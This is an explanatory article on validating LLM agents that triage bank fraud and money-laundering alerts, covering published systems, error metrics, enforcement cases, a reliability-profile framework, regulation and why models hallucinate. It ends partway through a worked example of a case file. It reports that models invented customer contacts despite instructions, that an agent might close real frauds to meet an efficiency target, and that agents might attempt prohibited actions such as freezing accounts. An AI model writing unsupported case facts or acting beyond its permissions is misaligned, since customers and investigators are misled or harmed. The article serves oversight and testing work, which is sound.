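# Testing and Validating LLM Agents for Fraud Detection and Other High-Stakes Decisions

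## What an LLM agent does in fraud screening and how its errors cause harm

Banks, card issuers and payment firms screen transactions for fraud and money laundering. There are far too many for people to review, so software checks them first and flags a small share of transactions or accounts as possibly fraudulent. Traditionally, a human analyst reviews each flag, called an alert, by looking through the customer's records, then either dismisses it or passes it on for action. In the past few years, researchers and firms have begun to give part of the analyst's job to LLM agents.

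A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. An LLM agent is an LLM that works through a task in several steps, choosing and calling software tools as it goes. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies its instructions, runs its tool calls (requests to other software, such as a database query or an account freeze) and keeps its records.

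The people with the most at stake usually never see the screening process. If the agent wrongly dismisses an alert, a theft or money-laundering scheme continues. Customers it wrongly treats as suspects may lose access to their own money.

### From alert to decision

Suppose someone uses a customer's card number to buy a $940 laptop from an online shop at two in the morning. The payment first goes through a scoring model, a statistical model that the bank has trained on past transactions. Before the payment clears, the model turns the amount, hour, merchant and card history into a single risk score. *FAA Framework* (Shuster, Zaloof and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which fixed rules check the payment, a predictive model scores the suspicious ones, and anything above a threshold becomes an alert for an analyst to investigate. The analyst's verdict later goes back into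 the training data.

Nobody investigates what falls below the threshold, so a threshold set too high can leave suspicious activity unreported. Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, investigated only groups of alerts with a risk score of 20 or higher. According to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine*, the U.S. securities regulator penalized the firm over the suspicious activity reports it missed; Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. An agent that receives only the alerts above such a threshold can't catch the cases it excludes.

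The laptop payment scores above the threshold, and the agent picks up the alert. It might fetch the transaction first, then the card's purchases over the last three months, then the delivery address. It finds that the customer has never used this address and that the card was used for two one-dollar payments at the same shop a few minutes earlier. Thieves make small payments like these to check that a stolen number works. The agent then writes a case file with its findings, the evidence for them and a recommendation. One complete attempt at a case is called a run, and the harness stores every tool call, result and message from the run in a trace.

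The agent can then close the alert as harmless or escalate it to a human investigator. It can also freeze the card itself if the bank has given it permission. After an escalation, the investigator may call the customer, freeze the account or, in the United States, file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) lists what U.S. rules require in a suspicious activity report (SAR): the subject's name, address and other identifying details, a date range, a code for the type of activity, and a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. The institution has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting the activity, or 60 if it can't identify a subject. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes. A false sentence in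 an agent's case file can end up in a SAR that names a person as a suspect, and law enforcement reads these reports.

### Why the agent comes after the scorer

Few published designs have an LLM look at every payment, although it could in principle. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 works on fraud and investigation and found that most use the model selectively or to support an existing fraud system.

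Having an agent investigate every transaction is impractical, largely because there are so many. In one experiment by Shuster and colleagues, an investigation used an average of about 205,000 input tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The dataset behind that experiment contains 1.85 million transactions, of which 9,651 are fraudulent. Investigating every transaction at that rate would take about 380 billion tokens. An agent's series of database queries and written analyses also takes too long for a payment that the bank must approve or decline on the spot.

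The scorer also works well. On the second of Shuster and colleagues' two datasets, a conventional classifier trained on that data did slightly better than their agent. But a scorer can't explain a case. A score of 0.87 gives an investigator no evidence to check and a customer no reasons to dispute. Agents take over the analyst's work of gathering evidence and writing it up.

### Two published designs

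The FAA (fraud analyst assistant) Framework investigates suspicious card payments. It starts from a transaction number and repeats three phases. In the planning phase, the model reviews the evidence so far and picks a lead. In the information-gathering phase, it writes and runs Python code that queries the transaction database or draws a chart, and a second model call interprets the chart. In the analysis phase, it relates the result to earlier findings and either starts the phases again or stops. A report-writing component then lists everything the investigation found and cuts the list to the most important evidence. The last component, the "detective agent", reads only that shortened report and decides whether the payment was fraudulent.

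Shuster and colleagues ran this system on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since surpassed by much stronger ones. They tested it on 500 transactions, half of them fraudulent, from two synthetic datasets. An investigation took about seven steps, and roughly a fifth of the steps contributed nothing to the final decision. On the first dataset, the system caught 98.4% of the frauds, and 97.6% of the payments it flagged were fraudulent. Those percentages are consistent with catching 246 of 250 frauds and wrongly flagging 6 of 250 legitimate payments.

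The model's ability to detect fraud seems to come mostly from the investigation. In a separate test for memorization of the data, the researchers showed it 50 bare transactions without any investigation. It labeled 29 correctly, close to chance, and recognized only 6 of the 25 frauds.

They also had an LLM grade the quality of the evidence, and this result deserves less weight. The LLM scored each piece for relevance, novelty, effect on suspicion and logical fit with the rest of the report, and it rated every piece relevant and consistent. But none of the four ratings compares the evidence with the transaction database, so an invented detail that suited the story could have scored well on all of them.

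Co-Investigator AI drafts the narrative section of suspicious activity reports (SARs) on money laundering. One component masks sensitive customer data before any outside model receives it. Another uses conventional machine learning to rank the likely types of crime, and a planning agent then starts the relevant specialist agents, such as those for unusual payment volumes, high-risk countries, odd locations or patterns of disputed charges. Another agent searches news and sanctions lists. A narrative agent writes the draft, a validation agent checks its amounts, dates and identities against the source data, and a human investigator edits the result.

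Naik and colleagues arrived at this design after first giving raw case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 and asking for a narrative. The models did reasonably well on clean, simple cases. When cases had several subjects and long transaction histories, the models invented customer interactions and transactions, even when explicitly told to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts took all the time that drafting had saved. Both models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the experiment is better evidence that such errors occur than of how common they are today.

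Six experienced investigators at a financial technology company evaluated the full system by rating its drafts from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency 3.06, while the detection of location anomalies scored 5. The paper converts these scores to percentages and describes the efficiency score, 3.06 out of 5, as a time saving of around 61%. However, nobody timed the investigators, and 3.06 is almost at the middle of the scale. The ratings also don't measure how many false sentences the drafts contained or how many real cases the system would have missed.

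It is hard to tell from the research literature how many financial firms run agents like these on live alerts. Gabani surveys 49 works on LLMs in fraud detection, content moderation and related security problems, and warns against counting each one as a deployment. Nearly all the evidence on agents that carry out whole investigations comes from the two systems above and CASE, which collects intelligence on scams. Firms have a reason to publish little, since a detailed description of a fraud control also helps people trying to get around it.

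### Ten thousand alerts

Some invented numbers make the possible errors easier to compare. In one month a bank's scorer raises 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are fraud. The agent handles all of them, with this result:

| | Fraud | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 190 | 1,960 | 2,150 |
| Closed | 10 | 7,840 | 7,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The miss rate is the share of fraudulent alerts that the agent closes (10 of 200, or 5%). Recall is the share of fraudulent alerts that it escalates (190 of 200, or 95%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates (1,960 of 9,800, or 20%). Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are fraudulent (190 of 2,150, or 8.8%).

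An agent can therefore find 95% of the fraud and still be wrong in more than nine of every ten escalations, because harmless alerts outnumber frauds by 49 to 1 and even a modest error rate among them produces many false escalations. Overall accuracy does not reveal this problem. The agent handles 80.3% of alerts correctly, whereas a program that closed every alert unread would be right 98% of the time and catch no fraud.

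Half the cases in the FAA test were fraud, compared with 2% of this bank's alerts. If the system kept its error rates from the first dataset, it would catch about 197 of the bank's 200 frauds but wrongly mark about 235 harmless alerts as fraud, and its precision would fall from 97.6% to about 46%. In practice, precision would probably be even lower, because harmless alerts are payments that a scorer has already flagged, and they should be harder to clear than ordinary legitimate payments.

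The table also includes the true answers, which the bank would not have. In practice, the 10 missed frauds are among 7,850 closed alerts, one in every 785, and nothing about them stands out. The table excludes fraud that the scorer never flagged, so the 5% miss rate describes the agent, not the bank's whole defense.

### Harm in both directions

In the hypothetical month, the agent escalates 1,960 harmless alerts to investigators. If each escalation also froze the customer's account, the bank would lock out about ten innocent customers for every fraud it stopped.

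During the pandemic, Bank of America's fraud filters wrongly denied people unemployment benefits, and customers suffered losses while their accounts were inaccessible. According to Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million*, the bank had to pay customers the money the filters had withheld, plus a further sum to each person for the harm the freeze had caused, and customers could seek more through a formal review. It also owed the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a $100 million penalty. The filters were not LLM agents, but the damage came from automatically refusing payment on the basis of an unreliable flag, and a bank would do the same if it let an agent freeze accounts on its own findings.

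The opposite error is closing alerts that deserve attention. The *Consent Order* against Community Federal Savings Bank in New York describes a case of it. The order was issued by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and federal savings associations in the United States. Community Federal had expanded its payment processing quickly since 2020 and used an automated system to triage its alerts. The OCC found that faults in the system's logic, data and methodology led it to close alerts that needed further review, and that it closed "a very high percentage" of the alerts it received. The order does not describe the system as an LLM, but banks are now considering giving the same job to agents. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it said repairs were well underway, according to American Banker's *Sponsor bank for Wise, Crypto.com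 told to fix AML program*. An outside consultant must now review the bank's past monitoring for suspicious activity that it never reported.

In October 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America for failures in its controls against money laundering and sanctions violations. Citing the OCC's order, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) report in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy* that between 2019 and 2023, 18% to 44% of the suspicious activity captured by the bank's system never reached an investigator. In 2024 some 200,000 alerts had no investigator assigned to them. The system followed fixed rules, and it is unclear whether any AI was involved.

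Staffing seems to have influenced what the bank set its system to find. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026) reports that FinCEN found management had focused on resources instead of fixing the problem. When the bank finally lowered its thresholds, it expected to need about 750 more staff and to conduct twice as many investigations. For most of the period, it had no objective limit on how much suspicious activity it was willing to miss. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* reports that the new settings led to nearly 8,900 reports that the bank should have filed earlier, covering about $4 billion. Some of that money was surely legitimate, since suspicious activity is not proof of crime. But IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* cites the Treasury as saying that reports came so late that they were of limited use to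 law enforcement.

### What an agent adds to these risks

The systems at Bank of America followed rules that a person could read, and they still made errors for years. An LLM agent writes free text and chooses its own next step, so it can fail in more ways.

The agent can put an unsupported statement in the case file, one that no record or tool result backs. For example, it might write that the customer confirmed the laptop purchase by phone when no such call took place. That statement is plausible in a fraud investigation, and an alert with it on file will probably be closed. Models made this type of error in the early trials by Naik and colleagues, where they invented customer interactions.

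Tools can also introduce errors that accumulate. A query for the card's history might return only the first hundred purchases, with no error message. The agent might then wrongly conclude that the customer has never bought from this shop, look for signs of theft, and interpret the next ambiguous result as one. Naik and colleagues argue that dividing the work among separate agents keeps one agent's failure from spreading to the rest. This is plausible when an agent crashes, but much less so when it returns a wrong answer in the right format. If the crime-type component ranks the wrong crime first, the planning agent starts the wrong specialists, and the investigation can go wrong even if each specialist does its own job correctly.

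An agent that draws on past cases can repeat their mistakes. Bank of America's system automatically released payments when an alert matched criteria that an analyst had once cleared as a false positive. Crowley and Priamursky point out that one wrong clearance could therefore become a standing rule. Co-Investigator AI stores earlier narratives and outcomes and uses them to draft new narratives, so it could also repeat earlier errors.

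Finally, tests may not show how an agent will perform in use. Most merchant names in one of the FAA datasets contained the word "fraud", and the model labeled every transaction fraudulent until the researchers deleted the word. This flaw was easy to spot because it ruined the results, but a similar clue that improved them would have been much easier to overlook. Institutions can also disregard test results or test the wrong areas. Bank of America's own validation reports repeatedly flagged badly set risk weights, and its 2021 recalibration lowered the weights overall, with "case load reduction" as a stated aim. At Community Federal, the internal auditor left high-risk areas out of the audit.

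## Setting the agent's permitted actions and the standard it must meet

In the invented month above, the agent missed 5% of the frauds. Whether it passed depends on the limit, and a bank that sets the limit after seeing the result can always choose one the agent meets. Testing therefore starts with a written claim about what the agent may do, under which conditions, and how well it must do it. The claim has to be falsifiable, meaning that some test result could show it to be wrong. For example, testers can check "The agent closes no more than 3% of fraudulent card alerts" by counting the frauds it missed, but "The agent triages alerts accurately" is too vague to test.

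Bank of America had no such limit for years, so its managers could watch the number of unreviewed alerts grow without exceeding any limit they had set.

### The operating boundary

Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard form for such claims. Hsu is a former acting head of the OCC, and the project's sponsor is MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks. Their Agent Reliability Profile is a short document about one agent at one institution. It contains the claim that the agent works reliably within its operating boundary, the written limits on what it may do, where, how independently and under which controls. In their notation the boundary is

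S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the agent's degree of autonomy, O the domain it works in, A⁺ and A⁻ the actions it may and may not take, and C the controls around it. The complete Profile adds the evidence, the minimum results, the conditions under which the claim expires, and the identity of whoever issued it.

The claim covers a single deployment, defined by the model version, harness, tools and access rights. The same product poses a different risk with read-only access to test data than with credentials for the live payment system. A vendor's test results can support but not replace a bank's claim, because the vendor doesn't know how the bank has configured the agent.

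For autonomy, Hsu and colleagues adapt the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who takes over when it can't continue. Applied to fraud alerts, the tiers look roughly like this:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads records and makes suggestions | The analyst, who is doing the work anyway |
| T1 | Carries out single actions, each at the analyst's request | The analyst |
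| T2 | Works through the whole alert, but a person approves every material action | The analyst |
| T3 | Handles alerts alone within set limits and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard | A person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts without anyone's approval, while software blocks anything outside the limits | The system, which enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterward |

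If nobody has specified an agent's limits or fallback, the agent gets the status U, for unprofiled. The institution must then specify what is missing, suspend the agent or formally accept a high risk.

An agent's tier depends on how the bank uses it as well as on its settings. If the software requires an analyst's approval but the logs show analysts approving everything within seconds, Hsu and colleagues classify the agent as T3, whatever the policy document calls it. They also warn that higher tiers aren't always more dangerous. At T3, safety depends on a person suddenly taking over after weeks of watching a competent machine, which people do badly, so a T4 system with a well-tested safe state may be safer.

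The operating domain covers the type of case, the data, the customers, the jurisdiction and the consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance and separate fraud alerts at a retail bank from several kinds of money-laundering alerts. The agent should also detect when a case falls outside its domain. If a card-fraud agent finds what looks like sanctions evasion in an alert, it should stop and pass the alert on, even if it could write a plausible case file.

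Actions fall into twelve classes, ordered mainly by how hard they are to undo. Reading records comes first, followed by analysis, drafting and recommending. Closing a case, classed as semi-reversible, and blocking a card, classed as partially reversible, come later. Moving money and filing a suspicious activity report are irreversible. Changing access permissions and creating other agents come last because both can extend what the agent can do. A Profile lists both the permitted and the prohibited classes. When several agents work together, the bank also has to consider what they can do jointly. For example, one might retrieve the data, another prepare a transaction and a third submit it, although none could do all three alone.

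For fraud work, the ranking seems to understate the risk of closing an alert. A customer with a blocked card will call the bank, often within the hour, and the bank can unblock it. If the agent closes an alert about a real fraud, the bank can reverse that decision only if someone finds the alert among thousands of other closed ones.

The controls operate at several layers. The model might have to cite a record for every statement, the tools might give it only read access, the harness might log every call and pause for approval, and the surrounding environment might block outside connections. The paper catalogues 55 controls and recommends testing the layers together, because each catches different failures. The most dependable way to prevent a forbidden action is usually to leave out the tool that performs it. An agent can disregard an instruction not to freeze accounts, but it can't freeze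 them if it has no freeze tool and no access rights to the account system.

### Results that averages can't offset

A Profile also contains floors, which are pass-or-fail conditions. Good results elsewhere can't make up for failing one. Testers check the floors before they calculate any graded score, and the institution can't issue the Profile if the agent fails even one safety floor. In Hsu and colleagues' example of an agent for money-laundering alerts, one floor is that no drafted narrative contains a fabricated fact. An agent that drafts 999 excellent narratives but invents a phone call in the thousandth therefore fails.

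The claim also expires. In both of the paper's worked examples, it lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls, whichever comes first. Each Profile lists the changes that cancel it and those that require only some retesting. A new type of case, a more consequential action or the removal of a critical control would normally cancel it. The paper also mentions a stricter alternative, in which the Profile lapses automatically after a set number of days unless someone renews it based on fresh information.

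Monthly renewal may suit fraud poorly because customers can take weeks to notice a payment they didn't make. A bank renewing its claim after 30 days will often not know yet how many frauds the agent missed in that time. It can check the permissions and controls monthly, but it will probably have to wait longer to measure the miss rate.

Many banks now let staff build agents on a shared internal platform. BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees do so. If a template on such a platform grants overly broad access, every agent built from it has the same fault, and reviewers looking at a single agent could easily miss it. Hsu and colleagues would therefore give the platform its own Profile, which would limit what any agent built there can do. A breach of that limit would cancel all of those agents' Profiles at once.

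### A profile for the agent with 10,000 alerts

The paper's own alert-triage agent works at T2 and recommends a decision, which an analyst must approve before anything happens to the case. The agent in the invented month closes alerts by itself, which makes it T3 and requires stricter evidence.

Suppose the bank sets the maximum miss rate at 3%, or 6 of the month's 200 frauds. The agent missed 10, so it fails. The bank could look for a better agent, but it could also narrow what this one may close. Say that 6,000 of the 7,850 alerts it closed had a risk score below 0.60, and that only 4 of the 10 missed frauds were among them. If the agent may close only those low-scoring alerts and must escalate the rest, it misses 4 frauds, or 2%. Investigators then receive 4,000 alerts a month instead of 2,150, and precision falls from 8.8% to 4.9%. That extra work is the price of the lower miss rate,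 and a bank that writes the limit down has to decide in advance whether to pay for it. (Four misses among 200 frauds are still too few to show with confidence that the true rate is below 3%.)

The bank might then write the following profile. All the values are invented.

| Entry | What the bank writes | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | T3: closes low-risk alerts alone and hands all others to an investigator | A handoff waits more than four hours or arrives without the evidence gathered so far |
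| Domain | Card-payment alerts on U.S. personal accounts | The agent closes a test alert from a business account, or one with signs of money laundering |
| Permitted actions | Read records, run calculations, draft case files, recommend, close alerts scored below 0.60 | The agent closes an alert scored 0.60 or higher |
| Prohibited actions | Freeze accounts, block cards, contact customers, move money, file reports, create or instruct other agents | Its access rights allow any of these, or a trace shows that it tried one |
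| Controls | Read-only access to customer data, a complete trace of every run, a working off switch | A tester finds a control missing or inactive in the live system |
| Missed fraud | At most 3% of all frauds and 10% of any one type | The agent closes more than that in a test with known answers |
| Unsupported statements | None that could change the decision; at most 0.5% of case files with any other | A reviewer compares the files with the records and finds more |
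| Expiry | One month, or any change to the model, instructions, tools or alert types | The agent is still closing alerts after the date or the change |

Each type of fraud has a separate limit because an overall miss rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose 10 of the 200 frauds are account takeovers, in which a thief gains control of a customer's login, and 3 of the agent's 4 misses are takeovers. The overall miss rate is only 2%, but the agent fails the test because it misses 30% of the takeovers.

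Unsupported statements get two limits because their consequences differ. A wrong merchant category in an otherwise sound file is a nuisance, and the 0.5% limit allows about 50 such files in 10,000. An invented customer confirmation can close a fraud case, so the bank tolerates none in the test. Finding none shows that the error is rare, but not that the agent will never make it. The more files the reviewers check without finding one, the lower the maximum plausible error rate.

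The bank also needs conditions that stop the agent. Some apply to a single alert: if the transaction history won't load, or two records conflict about who made the payment, the agent must hand the case over instead of closing it. Others should stop all closing at once:

- The agent tries a prohibited action, even if the software blocks it.
- The trace of any run is incomplete.
- The agent closes more than 70% of a day's alerts, when 60% is normal.
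- A reviewer finds an invented customer contact in a closed case.

The limit on the closing rate is crude, since a quiet day with many harmless alerts could trigger it. But it works on the same day because it doesn't depend on finding out which alerts were truly fraudulent. It might have prompted someone at Community Federal to examine its triage system before the OCC did.

Testers can check each stop condition by triggering it. They can disconnect the transaction database, delete part of a trace or feed in a batch of unusually harmless alerts, then see whether the agent stops closing alerts. They should also check where the alerts go next. With the agent off, the investigators' load rises from 4,000 alerts a month to 10,000, and without a plan for the increase, alerts will sit in a queue, as they did at Bank of America. The definition of T3 includes a person taking over when the agent can't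 continue, so a bank that claims T3 but doesn't have enough people to take over hasn't met the definition.

### Who has checked the claim

A written Profile doesn't prove that the agent behaves as described, so Hsu and colleagues use levels to record how thoroughly the Profile has been checked. At Level 1, the asserted Profile, the institution compiles the claim from its own documents and settings without running the agent. This can still reveal problems, such as a policy that calls for read-only access when the agent's credentials allow it to change records. The institution must record that conflict in the Profile. At Level 2, the validated Profile, the institution tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, the verified Profile, a qualified outside assessor runs the tests in that environment and signs the report.

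The level can differ between parts of the claim, and the weakest part sets the headline:

L = min(L_T, L_O, L_A, L_C)

The agent's headline level is the lowest level that any of its parts has reached, which prevents a bank from advertising only the part that was checked best. If an outside firm has verified the fraud agent's permissions and controls (Level 3) and the bank has tested the agent's domain (Level 2), but nobody has tested the handoffs to investigators (Level 1), the headline level is 1.

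These levels can't be used to compare two banks' agents fairly, because each bank tests on its own systems and cases. The proposed solution is a separate benchmark in a shared environment with hidden, changing test cases. This benchmark would be somewhat less realistic, so a good result on it wouldn't raise the level of the Profile.

Level 3 makes it harder for a bank to misreport its results. It is less clear how much it would help with badly chosen tests, since the outside assessor uses the same testing tool under the same requirements. An independent firm could overlook high-risk areas, as Community Federal's internal auditor did, if the bank drew the boundary too narrowly. Hsu and colleagues require a record of the conditions and actions tested, which would at least let a careful reader see such gaps. They haven't settled who would qualify as an assessor or how to handle conflicts of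 interest.

The Profile is a working draft from September 2026, with little practical evidence behind it so far. The authors list compiling Profiles for real deployments as a next step, and they don't yet know how consistently two reviewers would classify the same agent, or which entries predict real incidents. They leave fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and cybersecurity to other frameworks. Leaving out fairness is a serious gap for a fraud agent, because the agent could meet every limit in the table above while escalating harmless alerts from immigrants' accounts twice as often as those from other customers. A bank would have to add its own limit on such differences and test it separately.

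### What financial authorities ask for

Generative and agentic AI fall outside the US guidance on model risk, which covers how banks develop, validate and monitor their statistical models and would otherwise be the obvious source of a standard. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the current guidance to national banks, excludes them because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The three federal banking agencies (the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) replaced the earlier guidance with the current version on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's version is known as SR 26-2.

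The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, and it excludes software that only follows fixed rules. In a fraud pipeline, it therefore covers the scorer that raises alerts, but not the fixed rules that run before the scorer or the agent that decides what happens to the alerts afterward. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on applying model risk principles to systems for detecting money laundering.

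The OCC bulletin doesn't name any guidance that applies to agents instead. According to Hsu and colleagues, SR 26-2 directs banks to their broader risk-management practices, which leaves each bank to work out what those practices mean for an agent. In April the agencies also planned to issue, "in the near future", a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. That request would collect comments but wouldn't itself set a standard.

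A bank whose software is outside the model guidance still has other legal duties, including detecting and reporting suspicious activity. If its agent wrongly closed alerts, the bank could expect an order like the one against Community Federal.

The broadest international text is a June draft from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) offers twelve practices that firms can choose from in proportion to their size and the risk of each use. They include assessing how much is at stake in each use of AI, testing and monitoring performance accordingly, and matching human oversight to the system's risk and autonomy. The practices aren't binding, and firms that follow them must still comply with local law.

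The final version of October 15 goes further on agents. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and higher-risk uses need closer oversight. The score of 0.60 in the invented profile is one such trigger. A bank could add others, such as a payment above $5,000 or a customer who has recently reported a scam.

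The FSB also dropped its earlier advice to treat AI agents as "synthetic employees" and now advises firms to recognize that agents don't reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. An agent told that there are too many false escalations might simply close more alerts, including real frauds, which a new analyst would know not to do. The bank therefore needs a limit on missed fraud alongside any efficiency target. In another passage of the final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB warns that agents' actions and capabilities can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts. The expiry rules in a Profile address the same problem.

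In November 2025 Singapore's central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk management under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess the risk of each. In July 2026 it published Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with industry partners. Hsu and colleagues describe SAFR as a reference model in which software checks an agent's identity, its delegated authority, the institution's controls and the risk thresholds before an action goes ahead, and keeps a tamper-evident log.

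Checks like these work well for the list of prohibited actions. If the fraud agent tried to freeze an account, the software would block the call because the agent has no authority to do so. The checks can do much less about a mistaken closure. If the agent closes an alert about a real fraud that scored 0.45, it is acting within its permissions and below the bank's threshold, so only someone who examines the case can discover that the decision was wrong.

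The European Union's AI Act is binding law. It classifies AI systems by use and requires risk management, data governance, logging and human oversight for high-risk ones. Systems that assess a person's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, but the same entry exempts those that detect financial fraud. A lender's credit-scoring model therefore has to meet these requirements, while an agent that only investigates card fraud isn't high-risk under this entry. The exemption may not cover a bank that uses the agent's findings to decide who gets a loan. As adopted in 2024, the Act applied the requirements to credit scoring from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, so the date that binds lenders depends on the Act's current text.

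The fraud exemption is easier to justify for a scorer that briefly delays a payment than for an agent that can freeze an account, although both detect fraud. A frozen account can harm a customer as much as a refused loan, as happened when Bank of America's filters cut off customers' benefits.

### Whether agents need a common standard

There is a reasonable case for keeping agents out of the model guidance. Its concepts fit software that turns data into a number, which a validator can compare with what later happened. An agent also chooses tools, writes text and changes records, and much of its risk depends on its access rights. Rules written for one generation of agents could quickly become obsolete, and banks might focus on meeting them instead of examining what their own agents do. Large banks can also devise their own controls. In its response to the FSB's consultation, JPMorgan Chase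 lists tracing every agent action to its source, granting the least access necessary, setting escalation boundaries for riskier actions and installing circuit breakers. It also lists continuous testing and a named person accountable for each system.

Hsu and colleagues accept that the exclusion has given banks more flexibility, but they object that it has also left the industry without a shared framework. Each bank and vendor describes its agents in its own terms, so supervisors have trouble comparing them or spotting outliers. They also fear that if an agent causes serious harm before a shared framework exists, regulators will have to respond hastily and will probably do it crudely. Hsu and colleagues have an interest in this argument, since they are offering the framework. But the problem they describe seems real, especially for smaller banks, which can't easily build a testing program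 like JPMorgan's and may have to rely on what a vendor tells them.

Excluding agents from the new guidance may have changed less than either side suggests. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and under the OCC bulletin, banks won't face supervisory criticism for not following it. Including agents would have given banks and examiners a common reference, but it wouldn't have required anyone to test an agent before letting it close alerts.

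Other bodies are now producing their own references. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026) lists a new Hong Kong framework for AI in banking, called ART, in the same week as the FSB's final practices. A common form such as the Profile would make agents easier to compare across these regimes. It could do so without tying banks to a particular technology, because it prescribes what a bank must disclose and leaves the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators.

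That restraint also means the form cannot settle whether a standard is good enough. Two banks could each hold a validated Profile for a fraud agent, one with a maximum miss rate of 1% and the other with 10%, and both claims would be specific, tested and true. Somebody would still have to decide whether missing one fraud in ten is acceptable. At most banks, that decision currently belongs to the same managers who pay for the investigators.

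## Checking the agent's statements against the records

Testers have to compare an agent's case files with the bank's records to find out whether it meets the limits that the bank profile above sets on unsupported statements. The agent can query the same records, so it isn't obvious why it would write anything they don't support.

### Why language models guess

Researchers call a model's plausible but false statements hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces them to both pretraining, when the model learns the patterns of a huge body of text, and post-training, when developers adjust how it answers.

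Their argument about pretraining compares writing with sorting. Suppose someone mixes valid statements with an equal number of random errors, and counts the model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write errors:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − corrections

The corrections are small when each question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match its training text. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, a model can't tell true statements from false ones unless it has seen the facts. For such facts, the error rate after pretraining should be at least about the share that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

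A bank customer's payments are a more extreme case, since they normally don't appear in the training text. The model has learned that fraud investigators often phone the customer, but it needs a tool result to determine whether anyone phoned this one. Without that result, it can still write a plausible sentence about a call.

Post-training could teach the model to admit the gap, but developers want good benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than the zero for saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. They propose stating in each question a penalty of t/(1−t) points for wrong answers, so that answering raises the expected score only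 if the chance of being right exceeds t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a guess with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6.

A later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tests the effect of such penalties on 4,326 factual questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered every question twice and declined if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models, but it also reduced accuracy (Gemini's fell from 71% to 61%), so a developer judged on accuracy would have reason to reject the method. Once the questions included the scoring rule, the method improved the score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, which is worse than declining every question. Newer models have since replaced these four, but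 a developer judged on accuracy would have the same incentive with any model.

Developers can train models to abstain. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy. But a model can abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-5 Mini declined to answer about half the questions. A fraud agent that did the same would leave investigators with much of their old workload.

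A bank can recreate the bad incentive in its own tests if its graders reward complete case files. An agent then loses points for writing "The records don't show whether anyone contacted the customer." Graders should give credit for that statement when it is true.

Giving an agent access to the records reduces false statements but doesn't eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model still gains by guessing when a search returns nothing useful. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) found that open-weight models also fabricate answers about documents supplied to them. With 128,000 tokens of text, the best model at its best setting did so 3.19% of the time, nearly three times the lowest rate with 32,000 tokens. Only 5 of the 26 models tested at 128,000 tokens stayed below 10%. Long transaction histories therefore increase the risk of fabrication.

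### Four errors in one case file

Suppose an alert concerns a customer who received money from several people and sent most of it abroad the next day. This is typical of a money mule, someone who passes on stolen money for a criminal. The agent recommends escalation and writes:

1. On March 3, the account received four transfers totaling $9,600.
2. On March 4, the customer sent $6,800 to a company in Portugal.
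3. In a phone call on March 5, she could not explain the payments.
4. She moved the money on quickly to hide its origin.
5. She had never sent money abroad before.

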